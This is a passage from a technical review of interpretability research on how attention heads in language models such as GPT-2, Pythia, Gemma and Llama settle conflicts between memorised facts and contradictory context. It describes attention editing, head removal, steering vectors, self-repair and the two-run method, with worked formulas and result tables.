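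Li and colleagues found a similar pattern for whole blocks. Removing almost any block lowered the probability of the memorised answer when the prompt contained no conflict, and raised it when the prompt contained a misleading paragraph. Only 6 of the 26 attention blocks and one MLP block raised this probability in all three conditions when removed.

General damage to the model could be a simpler explanation for some of this pattern. Gemma named the right capital 94.1% of the time without a conflict and 1.1% of the time after a misleading paragraph, and damage of any kind can hardly raise the first figure or lower the second. Damage explains the results for individual heads less well, because removing L8H0 or L15H6 still helped the context answer after a paragraph. It also wouldn't explain how the heads differ from each other, but four heads in one model are too few to show how common such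 reversals are.

Li and colleagues also built a theoretical model to show how a single head could serve both sources. It has two layers with one head each. The lower head is a previous-token head. The upper head can attend either to the word that followed the trigger earlier, and copy it, or to the subject, and output the stored answer. It gives the memorised answer when

exp(a_m) · w_m > exp(a_c) · w_c

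and otherwise the context answer. Here a_m and a_c determine how strongly the head attends to the subject and to the word it could copy, and w_m and w_c determine how strongly it writes the answer in each case. Suppose a_c is 2, a_m is 1 and w_c is 1. With w_m at 2, the two sides are 5.4 and 7.4, and the context wins. With w_m at 3, they are 8.2 and 7.4, and memory wins.

Removing the lower head changes the upper head's input but not its weights. The upper head can then no longer find the word to copy, and it outputs the stored answer instead. The researchers also prove that, in a simplified setting, ordinary training can produce a head with these two roles, but the proof doesn't show whether L9H3 in Gemma works this way.

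### Conflicts between two stored facts

The same heads can also contribute to both answers when both come from the weights. *Where Knowledge Collides* describes four models trained on invented biographies, 1,000 of which contradicted another biography of the same person, such as by naming a different university. For each conflict, the researchers ranked heads by how much they contributed to each answer and kept the top 30 for each. After they removed the heads that contributed strongly to both answers, an average of 7 to 14 remained, depending on the model. With real-world facts, 5 to 11 remained.

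More than half of the heads that supported one university also supported its rival. This is expected of heads that promote a type of answer, as L15H7 seems to do for places. Such heads matter for getting the model to name a university, but they contribute little to which of the two it names.

To find heads that handle conflicts in general, the researchers selected those that ranked near the top for either answer in at least half of the 1,000 conflicts. This left 5 heads in GPT-2 XL and 27 in Llama 3.2 1B. The researchers then replaced these heads' outputs with those from a copy of the model that had never been given the contradictory biographies, and counted how often the answer switched to the other fact.

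The comparison is fairest for Llama, because its 27 shared heads are almost as many as the 30 the researchers chose separately for each prompt. Replacing the shared heads switched 47% of the answers about invented people and 29% of those about real-world facts, while replacing the heads chosen for each prompt switched 81% and 53%. Which heads matter thus depends a good deal on the particular fact. The researchers conclude that a universal circuit for conflicts is unlikely, but they describe their search as coarse and don't rule one out.

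### Conflicting examples and long documents

Attribution can also show how a head's contribution changes when a conflict enters the prompt. Jiao and colleagues studied prompts with one bad example among the worked examples, and looked for the heads whose preference for the correct rule fell most when the bad example appeared. Most of these heads, which they call susceptible heads, were in late layers.

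The paper also identifies vulnerability heads, which attend unusually strongly to one position in the list of examples and whose output changes sharply when the example there is bad. These heads were mostly in early and middle layers. Masking them reduced how much the susceptible heads contributed to the wrong rule, so part of the vulnerability heads' influence passes through those later heads. Attribution alone would have assigned that part to the late layers. The paper reports that masking a few of the identified heads improved performance by more than 10%.

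*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) extended attribution to long documents in which the answer requires some interpretation. For example, a head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" and raise the score of "Yuki", the person the text connects with the tower. Methods that select heads by their attention to the answer itself miss such heads.

A head's output is a sum over the positions it reads from, so one can divide its contribution further. For an answer with unembedding vector w, the part that comes from position j is

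φ_j = A_ij · (w · W_O W_V x_j)

Gema and colleagues summed these parts over the passage containing the relevant fact, then subtracted the average contribution of equally long passages elsewhere in the document. A head scores highly only if it raises the right answer using information from the relevant passage.

They tested the ranking on six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters by replacing each selected head's query with an average one, so that where the head attended no longer depended on the question. In Qwen3-8B, doing this to the top 50 heads lowered the answers' overlap with the correct text from 0.401 to 0. Using the top 50 heads from the best older method, which ranks heads by attention to copied words, lowered it to 0.292, and using random heads barely changed it. The models could still answer questions about well-known facts and do simple arithmetic.

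This is better evidence for a separation between retrieval and recall than the small conflict studies provide. However, the test did not put the two in conflict, because none of the prompts contradicted a fact stored in the model.

This test could be circular, because removing heads that raise the right answer's score will naturally lower that score. Gema and colleagues therefore also removed heads that raised the score mainly because of text outside the relevant passage. Removing these heads had about as little effect as removing random ones, so a large contribution to the answer wasn't enough to make a head important.

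Taking into account what a head writes didn't help in every model. When Gema and colleagues ranked heads only by how much more they attended to the relevant passage, the results were about as good in two models and better in Gemma 3 27B. In Gemma, removing 20 heads chosen this way left a score of 0.118, compared with 0.369 when the ranking was also based on what the heads write.

Gema and colleagues also compared their ranking with activation patching, which replaces a head's output with one from another run and so includes indirect effects. Both methods pointed to late layers, but they agreed on only 2 of the top 10 heads in Qwen3-8B and 3 of the top 10 in Gemma 3 12B. Gema and colleagues therefore treat their top heads as important collectively and don't claim that each one is important by itself.

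## Editing the attention pattern to change the answer

Head attribution estimates how much a head contributes to an answer. Experimenters can test the estimate by changing that contribution during a run and checking whether the answer changes. Ortu and colleagues did this with L10H7 and L11H10, the two suppressing heads of GPT-2 small. Memorised answers became rarer when they removed both heads, and much more common when they multiplied both heads' attention to the context answer by five.

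The literature uses "ablation" for both interventions. Dotsinski and colleagues apply it to the fivefold increase, although it usually means removal, which had the opposite effect here. Comparing results between papers therefore requires checking the formula each one uses.

### Four operations

The softmax turns a head's query-key scores s_ij at the reading position i into attention weights:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

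These weights form one row of the attention pattern, and they add up to one. The head's output is

h_i = Σ_j A_ij · u_j, with u_j = W_O · W_V · x_j

Here u_j is the vector that the head would write if it gave all its attention to position j.

Multiplying one entry after the softmax changes a single term of this sum:

A_ij → α · A_ij

h_i → h_i + (α − 1) · A_ij · u_j

The row now adds up to 1 + (α − 1) · A_ij. The head writes α times as much from position j as it did before, and the same amount from every other position. Ortu and colleagues made this edit with α set to 5.

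Blocking an entry before the softmax sets its score to minus infinity. Since e to the power of minus infinity is zero, the entry disappears from the denominator too, and the other weights grow to fill the gap:

s_ij → −∞

A_ik → A_ik / (1 − A_ij) for every other position k

The attention weights in the row still add up to one, so the head writes nothing from the blocked position j but more from the other positions. If position j had an attention weight of 0.9 before the edit, the head now writes ten times as much from the others.

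An experimenter can also set A_ij to zero after the softmax, the multiplication above with α = 0. The other weights keep their values, so the row adds up to 1 minus the original A_ij. Papers use "knockout" for both versions. Geva and colleagues set the scores to minus infinity, while *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) sets the weights to zero.

Scaling a whole head replaces h_i with α · h_i. This leaves the attention pattern unchanged but has the same effect as multiplying every entry in the row by α, so that the row sums to α. A positive α changes only how much of the same mixture the head writes. A negative α also flips the sign of the output, so a head that normally raises the logit of "Warsaw" lowers it. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu and colleagues multiplied the vectors W_V · x_j by α, which has the same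 effect.

Removing a head replaces its output h_i with zero. This blocks the information from "Google" and everything else the head carried, including anything it adds on every prompt. Some experimenters use the head's average output instead, to keep that constant part.

The table applies the four operations to the suppressing head from the invented example, assuming it gives "Google" a weight of 0.6. Each unit of weight lowers Google's logit by 2.0. The weights in the last two rows are the ones that would have the same effect.

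| Operation | Weight on "Google" | Weight on other positions | Sum of the row | Contribution to Google's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | −1.2 |
| Multiply the entry by 5 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 3.4 | −6.0 |
| Block the entry before the softmax | 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Scale the head by 5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 5 | −6.0 |
| Remove the head | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column includes only what the head reads from "Google". If the other positions contribute nothing to either answer, blocking the entry has the same effect on the logit gap as removing the head, and multiplying the entry has the same effect as scaling the head. In a real model, the other positions usually contribute something, so the results differ.

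### Steps of an edit

An experiment of the kind that Ortu and colleagues ran has five steps:

1. Choose one or more heads, usually by attribution.
2. Choose the reading position and the source position. In the iPhone prompt, these are the final "by" and "Google". If the context answer has several tokens, each has its own entry.
3. Choose the factor α by trying several values on prompts set aside for this purpose.
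4. Run the remaining prompts twice, with and without the edit.
5. Count the memorised answers, the context answers and the answers that match neither.

The second step is simple when the experimenter scores only the next token, because only one row of the pattern matters. If the model writes a whole sentence, each new token adds a row, and the experimenter has to decide whether to edit those rows too.

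Separate prompts matter in the third step because a factor chosen for its success on some prompts tends to do better on those prompts than on new ones. Ortu and colleagues tried 2, 5, 10 and 100 and kept the factor that gave the most memorised answers. They don't mention setting aside prompts for testing. With four candidates and 10,000 prompts, choosing and testing on the same prompts wouldn't have inflated the result by much, but it could in a search over many heads and factors on a few hundred prompts.

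### The invented example, completed

Before the edit, Google's logit was 15 and Apple's was 12. The suppressing head contributed 0.6 × −2.0 = −1.2 to Google's logit. Multiplying the weight by 5 changes the contribution to −6.0, which lowers Google's logit by another 4.8:

Google: 15 − 4.8 = 10.2

Apple: 12

The logit gap falls from 3 to −1.8, so Apple is now about six times as likely as Google, even though the edit added nothing to Apple's logit. The calculation assumes that the final normalisation and all later blocks stay the same.

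After the edit, a third token with a logit of 12.5 would beat both and become the model's answer. In the unedited run, it would have ranked second to Google. Whether suppression produces the memorised answer therefore depends on which token ranked second before the edit.

Google and Apple tie when the attention weight is multiplied by 3.5, and larger factors put Apple increasingly far ahead. Doubling the weight would leave Google ahead, at 13.8.

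The edit changes the answer by setting the attention weight on "Google" to 3.0. No ordinary run of the model could produce this result, because the weight can't exceed 1. At a weight of 1, the head would contribute −2.0 and Google would still lead Apple by 14.2 to 12. The edit therefore shows that this connection can control the answer when strengthened beyond its normal range, but not that the model normally settles the conflict there.

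### Ortu and colleagues' results

In GPT-2 small, Ortu and colleagues multiplied the attention weight from the last position to the context answer by 5 in two heads, L10H7 and L11H10. This raised the share of memorised answers from 4% to about 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same edit to three heads raised it from 30% to about 50%.

The paper stresses that this required editing only two of 33,264 attention entries in GPT-2 and three of 270,848 in Pythia. The GPT-2 total corresponds to 231 entries in each of the 144 heads, as in a 21-token prompt. These fractions would be even smaller for longer prompts, so they are a poor measure of the method's precision. A better sign of precision is that all the edited entries connect the same two positions, the end of the prompt and the false answer.

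A factor of 5 gave the best result in both models, which the edit's direct effect alone doesn't explain. For a given prompt, that effect on the logit gap is proportional to α − 1, so if a factor of 5 moves the gap towards the memorised answer, factors of 10 and 100 should move it further. At these larger factors, later blocks, which also read the enlarged vector, probably changed their output in response, or a third token may have taken first place, and direct attribution can't predict either change.

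Removing the two heads from GPT-2 cut memorised answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. This is better evidence about how the ordinary model works than the effect of strengthening them, because removal adds no unnatural weights. Strengthening the heads fivefold raised memorised answers to 50%, which shows how many context answers stronger suppression would change. The other half did not change, perhaps because the initial gap was too wide or because the heads attended too little to the false company.

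If the count compares only the two candidates, a share of about 50% also doesn't mean that the model wrote the memorised answer half the time. When Dotsinski and colleagues applied the edit to 4,329 prompts that ended in a question, 1,403 answers matched neither candidate, although their filter had left no such answers before the edit. This is what we would expect from the invented third token.

### Blocking connections

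Before these edits, Geva and colleagues used attention knockout to find out when information reaches the last position, so they blocked a connection in every head of several neighbouring layers at once. This meant 225 heads in GPT-2 XL and 80 in GPT-J. Ortu and colleagues edited only a few known heads because they wanted to change the answer.

The drops of up to 60% for the subject and 35 to 45% for the other words are relative, so a 60% drop could mean that the probability fell from 0.5 to 0.2. The effect of the non-subject words peaked in earlier layers than the subject's effect, even when the prompt mentioned the relation and the subject in a different order. This makes it less likely that the order of the peaks merely reflects word order.

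Geva and colleagues contrast their knockout method with that of Meng and colleagues, which restores a vector after adding noise. Restoration tests whether the vector holds enough information to recover the answer, while a knockout tests whether information has to travel along a particular connection. But a knockout also increases the weight on every connection it leaves open, and part of a drop in probability could come from those larger contributions. Setting the weights to zero after the softmax avoids that problem but makes the heads' output smaller than normal.

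Jin and colleagues used the zeroing version on conflict prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. Q: What is the capital of France? A:". They blocked the last position's attention to one part of the prompt at a time, in windows of nine layers of GPT-2 XL. In the question, the relation ("capital") mattered first, in the early to middle layers, and then the country. Geva and colleagues found the same order in prompts without a conflict.

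When the model's answer was Paris, blocking "Rome" in the middle to late layers made that answer more probable, while blocking the first "France" made it less probable. So the false sentence seems to support both answers, since the model can copy "Rome" from it or use its mention of France to recall Paris. The country in the question also contributed to recall, but less.

A model's answer can match a stored fact without coming from memory. In a variant of the experiment, Jin and colleagues put a true sentence about the capital before the false one, and GPT-2 XL gave the true capital 97.6% of the time. Copying the capital from the true sentence and recalling it from the country's name would give the same answer, but the blocking results suggested that the model copied it.

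### Scaling one head

Yu and colleagues scaled one head at a time. They chose each factor on the same 200 prompts that they had used to find the heads, and then tested the choice on the full set of capital prompts. The strongest result came from the memory head of Pythia-1.4B, L15H7, with a factor of −0.7. Context answers rose from 26% to 86.2%, and memorised answers fell from 43% to 4%. (The abstract gives 88% for context answers, and the appendix lists a factor of −1.5 for the same head.)

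A negative factor reverses a head's effect instead of just removing it. Suppose L15H7 adds 2.0 to the lead of "Warsaw" over "London". Removing the head would cut that lead by 2.0, but a factor of −0.7 would cut it by 3.4, because the head would then subtract 1.4 from the lead instead of adding 2.0. Some of the answers that changed might therefore have stayed the same if the head had only been removed, so the result overstates how much they depended on L15H7 in an ordinary run.

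The edit also changed the form of the answers. Before the edit, 7,961 of the generated texts began with "The capital of [country] is". Afterwards, 57,440 did, more than 90% of the total, and 92% of these named the city given in the prompt. In one example, the unedited model wrote that Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda, while the edited model named Tirana, the city in the prompt.

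Once a model has begun to repeat the false sentence, its simplest continuation is the false city. Yu and colleagues suggest that turning down the memory head makes the model attend more to the prompt and copy from it, but they say this needs more experiments. If they are right, the 86.2% partly reflects a change in how the model started its answer, and a test that scored only the first token after "A:" would have missed it.

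The share of answers that matched neither city fell from about 31% to 10%, while context answers rose by 60 points, so about a third of the net increase came from prompts where the model had previously named neither city. In 77% of these earlier failures, it had only repeated the country's name. The paper states that 83% of those failures became memorised answers, but it must mean context answers, since memorised answers made up only 4% of the total after the edit.

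Scaling was much less effective in the other direction. Strengthening L15H7 raised memorised answers from 43% to only about 50%. Strengthening the in-context head raised context answers by 12 points but cut memorised ones by about 20, so more answers must have matched neither city. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention alone may not be enough to improve recall, because MLP blocks store much of the factual knowledge.

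Turning down L15H7 also removed the effect of frequency, so each answer's rate was about the same for common and rare countries. Strengthening the in-context head did not remove this effect, and it hardly raised the rate of context answers when the false city was common.

Ortu and colleagues had more success in producing memorised answers and offer several possible reasons. Their prompts had a different format and covered more topics, which may have helped them find more specialised heads. They also edited single connections instead of whole heads. The formulas suggest another reason, which is that Yu and colleagues tried to strengthen a head that favours the true answer, while Ortu and colleagues strengthened heads that lower the score of the false one.

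### Removing many heads

Jin and colleagues removed heads in bulk, using eight models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. They chose the heads by path patching, which measures what happens to the answer when one head receives its output from a different run. To score heads for the context answer, they proceeded as follows:

1. Run the conflict prompt and store the output of every head.
2. Replace the false city with a placeholder for an unknown word, run the prompt again and store the outputs of the heads.
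3. Run the original prompt once more, holding every head at its stored output from the first run, except for one head that gets its output from the second.

The head's score is the amount by which this replacement reduces the lead of the context answer:

S = [P(context) − P(memorised)]_original − [P(context) − P(memorised)]_patched

The other heads stay frozen, so the change can't affect them, but it can affect the MLP blocks. To score heads for the memorised answer, the researchers replaced the country with the placeholder instead and reversed the two probabilities.

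They then set the most harmful heads to zero, choosing those with the lowest memory scores to favour memory and those with the lowest context scores to favour the context. They tried removing between 1 and 15% of all heads on 200 development prompts, and 5% usually worked well. In GPT-2 XL, this is 60 of 1,200 heads.

The table gives the average results for capitals across the eight models. The shares include answers that matched neither city in the denominator.

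| Heads removed | Memorised answers | Context answers | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 50.3% | About 0% |
| To favour memory | 93.7% | 3.0% | About 3% |
| To favour context | 7.8% | 88.8% | About 3% |

The choice of heads mattered a good deal. When Jin and colleagues ranked the heads by gradients, which estimate how sensitive the output is to each head, removing them raised memorised answers to only about 72% on average. The heads were removed in the same way under both rankings, so path patching evidently found better heads to remove.

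Instructions were an unreliable alternative to attention editing in these models. With a prompt to answer from internal memory and ignore the context, Llama 2 13B's share of memorised answers fell from 60.6% to 0.4%.

The results are compatible with those for GPT-2 small, even though removing two heads there made memorised answers rarer. Those two heads suppress the copied answer, whereas the heads that Jin and colleagues removed to favour memory worked against the memorised answer.

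Jin and colleagues tested whether the method generalises by choosing heads using only the capital prompts and removing them on other facts. In GPT-2 XL, the share of memorised answers rose from 42.2% to 74.4% for official languages, from 37.2% to 50.9% for the countries that cities belong to, and from 41.5% to 53.1% for the continents of countries. They conclude that they have found universal memory and context heads, but all of these facts are geographical. The heads that Yu and colleagues scaled also worked on geography but failed on the more varied CounterFact prompts.

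Even within geography, some transfers failed. In OPT-1.3B, a model from Meta, removing attention heads to favour the context cut memorised answers about continents from 19.2% to 1.6%. Counting only memorised answers would make this look like a success, but context answers also fell, from 80.8% to 44.1%, so more than half of the answers now matched neither the memorised fact nor the context.

Jin and colleagues also tested their method on general questions with retrieved passages and report an average gain of 6.2% in recall, which measures whether the response contains the right answer. That figure matches the runs that both removed heads and instructed the model to use the context. Without the instruction, removing 3% of the heads raised recall by an average of 4.8 points across the three models.

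### Whether copying is easier to induce than recall

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, found an imbalance similar to that of Yu and colleagues without editing attention. They used a steering vector, a fixed vector that an experimenter adds to the residual stream at chosen positions:

x → x + α · v

The vector v is the difference between two averages of the model's vectors for false answers. One average comes from sentences that answer the question, such as one that places Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, in the Americas. The other comes from sentences that mention the false answer in an unrelated remark, such as one about heirloom seeds that mentions the Americas. A positive α makes the false answer look more like part of an irrelevant remark, and a negative α makes it look more like an answer to the question.

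A factor of −3 was enough to induce copying, and it worked at several positions in the prompt. Restoring recall required a factor of 30, worked only at the tokens of the false answer, and made the model's text less fluent. Factors of 100 in either direction made the output incoherent.

"Easier" in the paper's subtitle refers to these conditions, not to the success rate. On one set of questions, recall peaked at 66% and 74% in the two models with 2 billion parameters, while copying peaked at 34% and 46%. The two tests used different prompts, so recall's higher rates don't show that it is easier to induce.

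The results of Jin and colleagues are also evidence against a general rule, because removing heads raised memorised answers by 44.0 points on average and context answers by 38.5. These results may differ from those of Yu and colleagues because of the number of heads involved, since Yu and colleagues changed one head at a time. If a model has several heads that can copy "London", strengthening one memory head or weakening one copying head leaves most of them able to copy it. Removing dozens of heads can disable many of the copying heads at once, and the memorised answer can then rank first without any increase in its own score.

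## Testing whether an edit holds up

In GPT-2 small, strengthening two heads' attention to the false answer raised the share of memorised answers from 4% to about 50%. This suggests that the two connections strongly affect which answer the model gives, but other explanations are possible. Any disturbance of that size might change the answer, or the edit might work only on the kind of fact used to choose the heads. The table lists six controls, with the iPhone prompt as the main example.

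| Control | Procedure | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random heads | Make the same edit in randomly chosen heads | Any edit of this size changes the answer |
| Other source positions | Strengthen the same heads' attention to "was" instead of "Google" | The heads' larger output matters, not what they read from "Google" |
| Held-out relations | Choose the heads on capitals and test them on authors | The edit works only for the facts used to choose it |
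| Unrelated tasks | Give the edited model arithmetic, or factual prompts without a conflict | The edit damages the model in general |
| Fluency | Let the edited model write on and measure the perplexity of its text | The right name appears in otherwise broken text |
| Answers that match neither | Count them before and after the edit | The context answer disappeared, but the memorised answer didn't replace it |

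The random heads should attend to "Google" about as strongly as the edited heads do. If a head gives "Google" an attention weight of 0.01, multiplying that weight by 5 changes almost nothing, so a comparison with such heads would make any edit look specific. Ortu and colleagues report no random-head control in their main text, and Dotsinski and colleagues report none in their replication. Random heads would probably have had much less effect, because attribution had picked out the two edited heads as the strongest suppressors in the model.

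When an experiment scores only a name, it is easy to overlook whether the text is fluent. Farahani and colleagues got incoherent text from steering factors of 100, yet it often still overlapped strongly with the desired answer.

### The fivefold edit in the replication

Dotsinski and colleagues repeated the edit to attention heads L10H7 and L11H10 on their refiltered prompts. The share of memorised answers rose from 4.98% to 46.15%, close to the original result, so the faulty filter in the original study doesn't explain the edit's success.

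Dotsinski and colleagues also made the edit with five other openings in place of "Redefine". The share of memorised answers then ranged from 30.8% for "Review" to 50.2% for "Validate", a spread of 19 percentage points, compared with less than 5 before the edit. They suggest that the edit amplifies the effect of the opening word. A simpler explanation, which their counts support, is that shares close to zero have little room to differ. For every opening, the edit multiplied the ratio of memorised to context answers by between 13 and 23. The increase was largest for "Review", which had started lowest, and the openings differed less in relative terms after the edit than before it.

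### Where the lost context answers go

The replication's most impressive figure is for prompts that end in a question ("What company developed iPhone? Answer:"), where 94% of the answers that matched either candidate were memorised ones after the same edit. The edit also produced many answers that matched neither candidate, which this percentage leaves out. The table gives the counts for GPT-2 small. Its last column is the total number of prompts minus the other two counts.

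| Prompt | Memorised | Context | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence, unedited | 304 | 5,794 | 0 |
| Repeated sentence, edited | 2,722 | 3,177 | 199 |
| Question, unedited | 2,158 | 2,171 | 0 |
| Question, edited | 2,751 | 175 | 1,403 |

The 94% is 2,751 out of the 2,926 answers that matched one of the candidates. As a share of all 4,329 questions, memorised answers rose from 49.8% to 63.5%, and 32.4% of the answers now matched neither candidate. (The zeros in the last column come from the filter, which had dropped prompts with other answers.)

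The edit eliminated 92% of context answers, which fell by 1,996. Memorised answers rose by only 593, or 30% of that fall. With the repeated sentence, the rise in memorised answers was 92% of the fall in context answers. These are net changes, so some answers may have moved from memorised to neither while more moved from context to memorised.

Dotsinski and colleagues take this as support for the view that the two heads suppress the copied answer rather than promote the stored one. The comparison between the two formats fits this view well. Once the heads suppress "Google", the top prediction is whichever token ranked next. That is usually the right company after "iPhone was developed by", but many other continuations are plausible after "Answer:".

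Missing knowledge can't explain the 1,403 other answers, because the team kept only questions that GPT-2 small answered correctly without the false sentence. So the edited model with the false sentence is not equivalent to the ordinary model without it. One possible reason is that the edit also multiplies by 5 what the two heads read from "Google" and write about Apple, a contribution that was below the average for their layers. A list of the 1,403 answers would help test this, but the paper gives only the totals.

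### Other topics and a newer model

The edit's effect also varies widely by topic, which the average over all prompts doesn't show. Dotsinski and colleagues used an automatic classifier to sort the 10,000 original GPT-2 prompts by subject, then applied the edit to each category separately. Memorised answers outnumbered context answers in only three categories: vehicles, computers and electronics, and internet and telecoms. In the others, the model still mostly gave the context answer. Vehicles and electronics make up more than half of the dataset, so they largely determine the average.

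The effect was weaker still on the 228 usable prompts from MQuAKE. Memorised answers rose from 2 to 8 on the 9 prompts about computers and electronics, but most other categories barely changed, and context answers increased in the people and society category.

Dotsinski and colleagues conclude that the important heads vary with the topic. But the categories where the edit worked are also the ones where the product's name usually contains the answer. In a prompt about the Nintendo DS Lite, suppressing the false company leaves two mentions of "Nintendo" for other heads to copy. Some of the answers counted as memorised may therefore have been copied from elsewhere in the prompt. Repeating the edit on vehicles and electronics, using only prompts whose subject doesn't contain the answer, would separate the two explanations.

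In Llama 3.1 8B, the edits had little effect. Switching off the one head that clearly favoured the context answer, or multiplying the attention of the two heads that most strongly favoured the memorised answer by 5, raised the share of memorised answers from 15% to only 22%. A random-head control would be especially useful here because editing other heads might also produce a change as small as 7 percentage points.

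### How later parts of the model compensate

Removing an important head may have only a small effect, because later parts of the model can make up for its absence. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed one attention layer at a time and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that might teach a network to cope with missing parts by randomly switching some off during training. They also found that late MLP layers tend to lower the score of the most likely token. If an attention edit makes Apple the most likely token, these layers might lower Apple's score and partly undo the edit.

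Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured compensation for single heads on ordinary text. They replaced a head's output with its output on an unrelated text and compared two changes in the logit of the correct next token:

self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so later parts of the model restored 0.3 of the missing 0.5.

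Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but the repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the head's removal, and the prediction improved. An experimenter therefore can't correct for self-repair with a fixed percentage.

Part of the repair comes from components that had been counteracting the removed head, as in copy suppression. If a head adds x to a logit and a later component subtracts 0.7x in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x.

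In the invented example, the logit gap between Google and Apple was 3.0, with the copying heads contributing +4.0 and the suppressing head −1.2. Removing the copying heads should lower the gap to −1.0 and make Apple the answer. But if the suppressing head then stopped writing, because there was no longer a predicted "Google" to suppress, the gap would return to +0.2. Google would still be the answer, and it would seem that the copying heads hadn't decided it.

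We need to measure whether real conflict prompts behave like this. Rushing and Nanda say that, anecdotally, induction heads and previous-token heads do not seem to be repaired. For other heads, a few MLP neurons often did much of the repair, but the neurons differed from text to text. For one head in Pythia-160M, each last-layer neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on at most 16% of the tokens examined, so holding a fixed set of neurons constant would not remove the effect.

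Another source of apparent repair is the final normalisation, because removing a head usually shrinks the number it divides by. Rushing and Nanda attribute up to about 30% of self-repair to this, though they treat the number as a rough indication. (One passage gives it as a share of the head's direct effect instead.)

This rescaling affects the logit of a single answer more than the gap between two. If the divisor shrinks by 2%, a logit of 15 for Google rises by about 0.3 and a logit of 12 for Apple by about 0.24. The gap of 3 grows by only 0.06, and rescaling can't change which answer has the higher logit. The distortion therefore has little effect on conflict studies that report the gap, but it can affect those that report one answer's logit or probability.

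### Corrections in the next layer

Compensation can also occur when an edit strengthens part of a model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring layers often write partly opposite vectors to the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, they scaled one layer's output by factors from 0 to 2 and measured what the next layer wrote. The opposition grew roughly in proportion to the factor. When they removed the output, the next layer's output sometimes pointed partly in the same direction as the removed one.

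The next layer doesn't oppose everything equally. For a small added vector Δ in certain directions, it responds by writing about λΔ, so the stream ends up with

Δ + λΔ = (1 + λ)Δ

Patrawala and colleagues found many directions with λ close to −1, where the next layer cancels the addition completely, and others with λ around 0.5, where it strengthens the addition by half. An edit's effect may therefore depend as much on the direction a head writes in as on the factor.

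Patrawala and colleagues observed this pattern in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, but not in GPT-2. This difference may not explain why the attention edit worked in GPT-2 small and hardly worked in Llama. The corrections were most pronounced in the first two thirds of the layers, but the heads that Dotsinski and colleagues edited are in layers 27, 28 and 31 of a 32-layer model. Layer 31 is the last, so no later layer could cancel its head's output. Patrawala and colleagues also scaled whole layers rather than single heads.

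Both teams warn that strong interventions put a model in states it never reaches on ordinary text. Some apparent compensation may be erratic behaviour in these states. Rushing and Nanda recommend holding the normalisation constant during the edit and not replacing a head's output with zero, which changes the length of the residual-stream vector the most. For an attention edit, one could also plot the logit gap against the factor and mark where the edited weight exceeds 1, its maximum in an ordinary run.

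### Several edits at once

Li and colleagues tested whether edits that each favour the memorised answer favour it even more when combined. They asked Gemma questions about capitals after a misleading paragraph. They ranked the edits by how much each one raised the probability of the memorised answer, then combined them, starting with the highest-ranked.

| Edits combined | Probability of the memorised answer |
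|---|---|
| None | 0.03 |
| Best 1 | 0.12 |
| Best 3 | 0.24 |
| Best 10 | 0.14 |

The last seven edits undid almost half of the gain. Li and colleagues explain that what each head does depends on its input. As in their two-layer model, an early edit can make a later head switch from copying the false answer to supplying the stored one. Removing that later head then does harm, even though removing it alone had helped.

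Their remedy, Just Run Twice (JuICE), has two parts. They first look for heads whose scaling helps, or at least does no harm, in each of three conditions: no conflict, one false sentence and a misleading paragraph. Four example prompts are enough for this search. They then run the model on the actual prompt without an edit and store what the chosen heads write. In a second run, they add a scaled copy of each stored output to what the same head writes now:

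One run: h′ → (1 + α) · h′

Two runs: h′ → h′ + α · h

Here h is the head's output in the unedited run and h′ is its output after the edits to earlier heads. The two formulas agree for the first edited head, where h′ equals h, but differ for later heads. Suppose α is −1 and a later head wrote "Google" in the unedited run but writes "Apple" after an earlier edit. The single-run version deletes "Apple", while the two-run version keeps it and subtracts the stored "Google". Li and colleagues prove that this happens in the two-layer model when copying dominates.

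The table shows average accuracy on six kinds of fact, where the correct answer is always the memorised one. The head-removal method comes from Jin and colleagues, with heads chosen on 200 prompts.

| Model | Edit | No conflict | One false sentence | Misleading paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | None | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Gemma | Head removal | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| Gemma | One run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
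| Gemma | Two runs | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 82.5% | 25.9% | 0.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | Head removal | 80.6% | 82.0% | 54.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | One run | 80.2% | 74.4% | 71.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | Two runs | 82.2% | 82.5% | 83.0% |

When there is a conflict, the second run raises accuracy in both models to nearly the level without one, which is roughly the most one could expect from the models' stored facts. Testing on prompts without a conflict also reveals damage that would be missed by testing on conflict prompts alone. Removing heads from Gemma lowered its ordinary recall by 17 points, and its recall of book authors fell from 73.0% to 33.3%. The two-run method left ordinary recall almost unchanged.

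The test also covers held-out relations, because Li and colleagues chose the heads using only capitals. When one false sentence preceded the question, Gemma named the right author 7.7% of the time without an edit and 75.5% of the time with the two-run method. Moving from capitals to authors is a stronger test of transfer than moving from capitals to official languages. The accuracy figures can't be used to tell whether the remaining errors followed the context or matched neither answer.

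Li and colleagues' results also suggest an explanation for the weak effect in Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama 3 8B, its predecessor, the single-run method raised accuracy after one false sentence from 11.0% to 77.4%. Li and colleagues chose heads by measuring how scaling each one changed the answer, which includes indirect effects that attribution misses. The models and prompts differ, but it seems more likely that Dotsinski and colleagues edited too few heads, or the wrong ones, than that attention edits work poorly in Llama models in general.

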